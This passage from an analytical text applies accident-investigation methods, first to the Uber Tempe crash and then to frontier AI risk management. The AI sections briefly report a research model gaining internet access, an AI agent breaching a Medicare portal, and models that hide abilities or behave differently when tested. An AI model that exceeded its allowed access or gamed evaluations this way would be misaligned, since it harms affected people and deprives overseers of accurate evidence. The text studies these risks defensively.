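| Operations management | Uber reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely reviewed videos of operators | Nobody in the car or the office noticed the phone |
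| Engineering | Engineers switched off Volvo's automatic braking during automated driving and limited their own system's braking | The car depended on the operator in an emergency |
| Operator | She looked at her phone instead of the road | She reacted too late |
| Street and pedestrian | The woman crossed at night, away from a crosswalk, with methamphetamine in her blood | She was in the path of a car that had not predicted her movement |

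Several of these decisions had sensible reasons when taken individually. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. Uber had given operators a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events, so one person could do both jobs and the company could run more cars. But together the decisions removed the automatic brakes and the second operator, and left one person to watch a system that seldom required her to intervene, on a route she had already completed 73 times.

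### What the inquiry recommends depends on where it stops

| Last level examined | Likely recommendation | What could still cause a similar death |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Dismiss her and repeat the ban on phones | Another bored operator |
| Car | Keep the record of a person's movement and restore Volvo's braking | A different software weakness with nobody watching |
| Company | Use two operators, monitor their attention and set up a safety management system | Another company that tests as Uber did |
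| State and federal government | Review each company's plan before it tests on public roads | A reviewer who overlooks the weakness |

Uber had already tried the first remedy. It had a ban on phones, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking it, dismissing nine and retraining nine. There may have been many more, because Uber checked videos infrequently and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Research that the NTSB cites also shows that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when failures are rare, so a replacement operator would have had the same difficulty.

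The NTSB made six recommendations, none of them about disciplining operators. In two, it asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments and evaluate them. In another two, it asked Arizona to require applications and have experts review them. In the remaining two, it asked an association of state vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to complete its safety management system.

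The board still named the operator's inattention as the "probable cause" and listed the company's and the state's failings as contributing factors. A reader who saw only the first sentence could easily conclude that the crash was one person's fault. Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, restored the second operator and installed cameras that detected when an operator looked away from the road. In its own simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo estimated that its standard braking would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. An independent test on a closed course also found that the car avoided a dummy or slowed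 considerably. Arizona had not changed its requirements when the board reported in November 2019.

### AcciMap, HFACS and CAST

Investigators can arrange the same evidence in other ways. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed from work on US military aviation accidents, provides ready-made categories. Leveson's Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is used after an accident and has the same control structure as STPA.

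| | AcciMap | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | List the people and organisations involved, place their decisions by level, draw causal links, write recommendations for each level | Collect the causes, assign each to a category, look for patterns | Define the hazard, draw the control structure, ask why each controller's actions seemed reasonable, look for flaws in the whole structure |
| What it shows about Tempe | How staffing and braking decisions combined | The phone as a violation and the unwatched videos as a failure of supervision | Arizona could suspend tests but received no reports that would tell it when to do so |
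| Main strength | One page shows the whole accident | Analysts can compare hundreds of accidents | It explains why people acted as they did |
| Main weakness | The analyst decides what counts as a cause | The original version stops at the organisation, so Arizona and NHTSA have no place | It takes time and needs detailed information |

The Tempe crash has served as a test case for such methods. *Models and methods for collision analysis* describes a study that applied eight of them to the crash, as part of a project on a road collision investigation branch for the UK. The researchers judged each method on systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical criteria, and recommended AcciMap together with an Actor Map, which shows who could have created the conditions for the crash. In a companion paper, *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon argue that using the two together directs attention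 away from the driver and pedestrian and towards wider influences. The RAC Foundation (2019), which published the full report, states that the comparison relied on expert judgement. The comparison therefore shows which methods these experts preferred, but not whether other investigators would get the same results.

Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, applied AcciMap, HFACS and Leveson's model to a canyoning accident in New Zealand that drowned six students and their teacher, and got considerably different results. Underwood and Waterson (2014) compared AcciMap, Leveson's model and an Australian government method on a fatal train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They concluded that the Australian method could also give a view of the whole system, despite coming from an older theory, and might suit working investigators better.

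Two people who use the same method can also disagree. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military version of HFACS with air traffic controllers. Agreement was low both between analysts and when the same analysts classified the same incidents again months later. A 2015 review by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell found more favourable results for HFACS in most published studies, but Wiegmann and Shappell had created the method. HFACS gives analysts a fixed list of categories, which should make agreement easier, so analysts who draw their own diagrams may well agree even less.

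These studies compare results with one another because no accident has a known, correct list of causes to check them against. A better test would be whether the recommendations prevented later accidents, but that would take years and many similar accidents. Until then, the taxi company could use HFACS to sort hundreds of minor incidents and AcciMap or CAST to investigate a death. Two analysts should work separately on any serious case and compare their results before they write recommendations. The comparison would show which causes only one of them found, and these may be errors or things the other overlooked.

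### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who had learned the outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had affected their judgement. Accident investigators are exposed to the same bias because they always know the outcome, and all the methods above begin with it.

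The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the events in Tempe were "predictable except for the exact time and place". But in early 2018, a manager looking at the record of Uber's test cars could have believed that the tests were going well. The cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car had hit something in only two.

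An investigator can reduce the bias by asking what somebody could have known before the accident. Uber could have known that operators might be distracted, because it had caught 18 of them with phones. It could also have known that people might cross away from crosswalks, since operators met them routinely and Uber trained for it, although its software did not allow for it. The danger from the street's layout was harder to foresee. A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath and may have encouraged people to cross, but ten years of crash records showed no pedestrian injuries there.

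Investigators can also look at similar decisions that ended well. If ten companies tested with one operator and only Uber's car killed somebody, the single operator cannot be the whole explanation. Investigators can also describe a decision to an engineer who does not know the outcome and ask whether it seems reasonable. Neither check removes the bias completely, since the investigator still chooses which decisions to examine.

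### Whether higher-level causes are too vague

Critics also complain that causes become vaguer as an investigation moves up the levels. The NTSB attributed Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture", a criticism one could probably make of almost any company after a fatal accident. A finding like this may be true of the company without explaining the death. Part of the board's evidence was that Uber seldom enforced its drug-testing policy, although the board found that operator impairment played no part in the crash.

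One reply is that investigators can replace the label with particular decisions. Uber's move to a single operator in September and October 2017 is as definite as a software fault, and the company could reverse it. Investigators can then ask whether a different decision would probably have changed the outcome. For Volvo's braking, simulations and a track test give a fairly clear answer. It is less certain that a second operator would have changed the outcome, but it is plausible, because a colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to the television programme.

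A second reply is that a higher-level remedy can prevent accidents that differ in their details. Preserving a person's movement record helps when the software reclassifies what it has detected. A competent review of test plans might catch that software weakness, as well as an untested brake or an exhausted operator. But the review's benefit is harder to demonstrate, because nobody can say which accidents it prevented.

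The best comparison for Arizona is Pennsylvania, which published guidance in July 2018. Companies that wanted a permit to test above 25 mph there needed a second operator or extra training for a lone operator. All six applicants had to supply more information before they received permits. Reviewers applying those rules would have questioned Uber's use of one operator at 45 mph. However, Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their guidance, so a state that wrote its rules in 2017 might not have asked about lone operators. The link between Arizona's inaction and the woman's death is therefore weaker than the link between the disabled brakes and her death. An analyst can mark the link to Arizona's inaction as uncertain on the AcciMap so that readers give it less weight.

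## Applying the levels to general-purpose AI models

The same general-purpose AI model may summarise contracts for a law firm, write software for a bank and answer a teenager's questions about medicines, and its developer learns of many of these uses only after release. The developer can still look for hazards, write a safety case and release the model to a few people first, but most of this is harder than it is for a taxi.

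### What transfers and what does not

Under general safety standards, a maker starts by stating what the product is for and what misuse it can foresee. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and assume a narrower system. A carmaker grading a brake fault can score how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, but an AI developer can't easily do the same for "a user asks about medicines", because the danger depends on who is asking and what they do next. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

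Failure statistics are also limited. A popular chatbot produces plenty of data on common failures, such as wrong answers, but hardly any on the rare disasters that worry regulators most. Developers also usually replace a model before they have a year of records on it.

Unlike natural hazards such as rain, people who deliberately misuse a system look for its weakest safeguard. Banks and airports have dealt with this problem for longer than carmakers have. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts and people make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A failure rate per attempt is therefore of little use without an estimate of how hard people will try.

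A system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Measurements on ordinary roads exposed the difference, and the company admitted the practice in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn similar behaviour in training without anybody intending it, and engineers cannot reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the model.

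| Level | What transfers | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Dividing an accident into steps and estimating each one; safety cases; staged release | Failure rates from past service; a complete list of operating conditions |
| Organisational | Independent review; authority to stop work; protection for people who object | Standards that state how much review each grade of risk requires |
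| Societal | Public limits on risk; incident reports; outside access to evidence | Approval of one product for one place, because one model works in many products and countries |

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has tried to calculate the risk from AI misuse roughly as nuclear engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Analysts choose a scenario, divide it into steps, and estimate the yearly harm without AI. They then pick tests that measure relevant abilities, ask experts how a model with a given score would change each estimate, and combine the answers.

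Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the scenario they describe most fully, criminal groups of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees. They copy the firm's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Without AI, the sum is:

groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success × cost per success

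10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each of these numbers rests on further estimates. To count the groups, the team started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware suppliers and assumed that 200 of them were groups of the right size. They then estimated the share of those groups that attack firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. Other plausible shares would give anywhere from 1 to 40 groups, so this factor alone could put the total anywhere between about $10 million and $410 million.

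Three ways of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. The team settled on 200, giving most weight to how much work ten people can do. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps that must all succeed, like causes joined by AND in a fault tree. The cost is $650,000 for recovery plus an average ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30 per cent of victims pay $550,000. As a check, the team scaled the ransoms up to all such criminals and got about $600 million a year, not far from the research firm Chainalysis's figure of $813 million for 2024.

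To add AI, they used two sets of 40 security tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They asked experts to estimate each factor, supposing that criminals had full access to a model and that a certain task was the hardest it could solve. The table gives the most likely values, rounded. The last two columns give the chance of success and the yearly harm, calculated by multiplying those values as above.

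| | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.9m |
| Yearly harm | $102m | about $260m | about $600m |

No single factor increases much, but their effects multiply, so on these estimates AI that solves every task makes this kind of crime nearly six times as costly.

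Multiplying most likely values is crude, so Murray and colleagues also ran a simulation that draws each factor from a range. For the AI of October 2025, 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion. The most common result was $103 million. Its closeness to the $102 million above doesn't mean that AI adds nothing, because in a skewed simulation like this one, the most common total can lie well below the product of the factors' most likely values.

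### How far to trust the experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. This takes weeks or months per scenario, so for the other eight scenarios the team used a language model to simulate five invented experts. The last two columns of the table also come from these simulated experts.

The two sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario nearly agreed on probabilities. For quantities such as the number of groups, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower, and the two estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. No record of actual harm is good enough to show which set was closer.

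Some questions were hard for anyone to answer. The team used Cybench scores to estimate how often victims would pay, although solving encryption puzzles has little to do with negotiating, and the human experts disagreed strongly about that step. For another factor, one expert's estimate was only a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of October 2025 than without it, partly because the simulated experts had replaced wide, skewed ranges with narrow ones.

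The reviewers did better in a small test. The team secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities that one expert was to check, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that experts can catch gross errors in the scenario without AI, where they can compare a figure with past attacks. It is weaker evidence that they can judge models that did not yet exist.

Murray and colleagues also note that their sum does not account for more criminals joining in as success becomes more likely. It probably understates rare, extreme losses, which they would model separately. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

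Comparisons within a risk model may be more useful than its totals. If a developer's safeguards removed only the help that AI gives with breaking in, the chance of success at this step would fall from 66 per cent back to 60, and the yearly harm would fall by about 9 per cent, or $24 million. If the safeguards instead kept new groups from entering the business, the harm would fall by about 17 per cent, or $43 million. The developer could weigh these gains against their cost, as ALARP requires, provided that the criminals cannot switch to another company's AI model.

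### Capability thresholds

Most developers use a simpler rule, promising extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A fire authority might similarly require sprinklers in any warehouse that stores more than ten tonnes of solvent. An inspector can easily check compliance, and the rule applies before a fire starts. But the ten-tonne threshold doesn't measure how likely a fire is, how many people it would kill, or whether sprinklers are enough.

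Developers also define their thresholds differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the cyber thresholds of three companies:

| Company and date of framework | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish |
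| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold, although the company still tests for the ability |

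OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on how much harm the model would add. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

Supporters of capability thresholds can reasonably answer that a developer can test a model now, whereas nobody knows how many criminal groups exist. A cautious threshold may also protect people better than an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and a risk model can help. If society would accept at most $500 million a year in losses from the ransomware scenario, the estimates in the table would place the threshold somewhere between the AI of October 2025 and AI that solves every task. Once models solve every task, the tests can no longer show which models are more dangerous, and the experts have to start again with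 harder tests.

### Twelve safety frameworks

After a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 12 developers published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries. A score of 100 per cent would mean the highest standard on every criterion.

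| Developer | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
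| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median overall score among the 12 companies is 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median is 20 per cent. Low governance scores are the hardest to excuse, because measures such as appointing a risk officer do not depend on scientific advances.

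None of the companies states an acceptance criterion like the one used for taxis, with both a severity and a probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the companies sets a precise limit on how often users may get past its safeguards. None commits to a process for finding kinds of risk it has not already listed, although this is the main purpose of a hazard analysis.

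Promises to stop development are also weak. The highest score for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short was 50 per cent, which only four companies reached. One of the four, xAI, writes that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to take account of competitors. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them. This is a version of the "no worse than what exists" test with a baseline that can keep getting worse.

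The scores have limits. They measure what a company has written, which may be better or worse than what it does. For example, xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. SaferAI helped develop the scheme from which the criteria come, and also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. Another rating, by AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5 because it also counts research and other evidence. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that was scored.

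### Internal and outside audit

Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for internal audit. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) argues that an internal audit team could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. But the team would cost money, and it might overlook the same things as the rest of the company. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

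Commitments to outside audits are also weak. Anthropic and OpenAI described some outside checks of their security, but neither firmly committed to checks at every level of risk. None of the 12 companies promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Anthropic's dealings with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show both the value and the limits of outside review. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. In a separate review that November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

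A board or regulator that relied on the August report would have expected more time to prepare than it had. However, Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but readers must take METR's conclusion largely on trust. A government body could examine the full evidence without publishing it.

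### A pause at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

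Pausing training is more like delaying a software release than halting 1,000 taxis in traffic, because it doesn't leave members of the public stranded. The company does lose time while its competitors carry on. The 35 seconds are also counted from when somebody gives the order, so they exclude the time taken to notice the problem and decide what to do.

OpenAI also introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that such a case can make about an advanced model:

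- The model lacks the ability to cause the harm.
- It has the ability, but safeguards would stop it.
- It is unlikely to try.

The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it fails as models become more capable. If a model hides an ability during testing, the argument can look sound when it is false. The third argument has the same problem, because a model may behave well only when it appears to be under test. A reviewer should therefore ask what the safety case would still prove if the model behaved differently during the tests than it does in use.

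### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Stelling and colleagues count risk culture as part of governance, but a published framework can show only what a company promises about it. How managers treat people who raise concerns is better evidence, though outsiders often find it hard to interpret.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR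 was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right, and parts of both could be true. A company has good reasons to keep information about its models from thieves and competitors, but dismissing people for breaking a genuine rule can still frighten their colleagues. A written agreement on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, made before any dispute, would protect both sides. In a later dispute, an independent person could compare what an employee said with what the agreement allowed.

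### Proposals for common thresholds

Each developer has a reason to avoid stricter limits than its competitors. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed minimum thresholds for all developers. Outsiders could check these thresholds, and any company could adopt stricter ones. Anterola and colleagues' threshold for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be based on the expected harm that AI adds, calculated much as in the ransomware scenario.

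Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how the developer releases the model. Suppose a model would add $400 million of harm a year if anyone could use it through the developer's servers. If only approved customers can use it, the harm might be a tenth of that, or $40 million. If the developer publishes the model so that anyone can copy and alter it, the harm might double to $800 million. A developer could therefore meet a common limit either by restricting access or by changing the model. These multipliers are hard to measure. The ones in this example are invented, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own as illustrative.

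Even the amount of harm without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. If regulators allowed AI to add 1 per cent to existing harm, the limit would be $5 billion based on the worldwide estimate and $166 million based on the losses reported to the FBI. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to justify any number.

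For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose measuring the pace of progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. One of OpenAI's thresholds already works roughly like this, requiring a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would fall far short of that. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research. Without a common definition, outsiders cannot tell which company is closer to the danger.

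### Duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, under which it must give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code also requires developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that the Code does not define this term and that experts do not agree on which methods qualify. One developer could submit a calculation like the one for ransomware, another could submit a few pages of description, and both could claim to comply.

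California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including their plans for models that only their own staff use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to write vaguely, because a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break.

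Both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. HSE's limit for industrial disasters in Britain also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, whereas the American laws set no numerical limit on probability. SB 53 also applies its threshold to each incident separately. The ransomware scenario involves about 128 successful attacks a year even without AI, each costing about $0.8 million, so none would come near the threshold however many there were.

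### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks on its own) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

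A delay of months would be remarkable in an industry with established reporting rules. Waymo told the federal regulator about the Santa Monica crash the same day. In the control structure, Australia had the authority to protect its portal but received no report that would have prompted it to act. Without one, its officials could not check which records were exposed, warn patients or look for the same weakness elsewhere.

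The remedy depends on where the delay arose. OpenAI needed better monitoring if it did not notice the breach for weeks, or a rule about whom to tell if it noticed in June. National reporting duties only partly solve this problem. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days, but that report does not reach the Australian government. A simple rule would require developers to tell the owner of the affected system at the same time as their own regulator.

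### Whether catastrophic risk needs its own models

Researchers also disagree about which risks this work should cover. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself or concern inventions that do not yet exist, especially when these questions draw attention away from how risk arises in particular systems.

Their best argument is that a model cannot hurt anybody until people connect it to something. The agent that breached the Medicare portal needed a network connection and a portal that let it in. On this view, asking whether the model is dangerous is like asking whether MCAS was dangerous without mentioning the single sensor, the missing page in the manual and the discount promised to Southwest Airlines. Kroll and colleagues add that developers who treat safety as a property of the model tend to look for technical remedies, such as better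 training or more tests, and leave deadlines and incentives unchanged. Meanwhile, people already lose jobs, public services and their freedom because of ordinary automated systems.

Jackson and colleagues, who reviewed the field after a workshop with 22 experts, concluded instead that methods from nuclear power and aerospace have limited use for the most advanced AI unless they are adapted. Those methods work when engineers can specify in advance how a system may fail, but a general-purpose AI model operates in open-ended conditions and its errors may be hard to recognise. They therefore want dedicated risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for some forms of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

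The strongest reason for separate models comes from safety science. Rasmussen's point about nuclear meltdowns, that people have to predict them and cannot wait for an accident report, also applies to an AI disaster that could kill millions of people or be irreversible. One model may also be used in thousands of products, so a dangerous ability in it is a common cause of harm that a separate analysis of each product could miss. Stelling and colleagues add that an advanced AI system, unlike a chemical plant, might interfere with risk management by concealing what it can do.

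On misuse, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Besides the model, the ransomware calculation includes criminals, software flaws, backups and victims who decide whether to pay, and most of its numbers would change if firms kept better backups. Kroll and colleagues' criticism applies more strongly to a capability threshold, which can leave out these other factors.

Loss of control is harder to reconcile. There are no criminal groups to count, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with a world without AI does not work in the same way. An analyst can still meet part of Kroll and colleagues' demand by describing a particular path to harm, including what the system could reach, who was supervising it and how they could have stopped it. OpenAI's research model and the Medicare agent are real cases to start from, although neither caused a catastrophe. Scenarios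 that go further beyond such cases depend more on judgements that nobody has been able to test.

The choice of scope also determines which harms are not estimated. Jackson and colleagues leave out lost jobs and biased algorithms, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for harms that spread gradually through society. A developer that used only these risk models could spend its whole safety budget on preventing cyberattacks and weapons development while a hospital using its product gave sicker patients less care.
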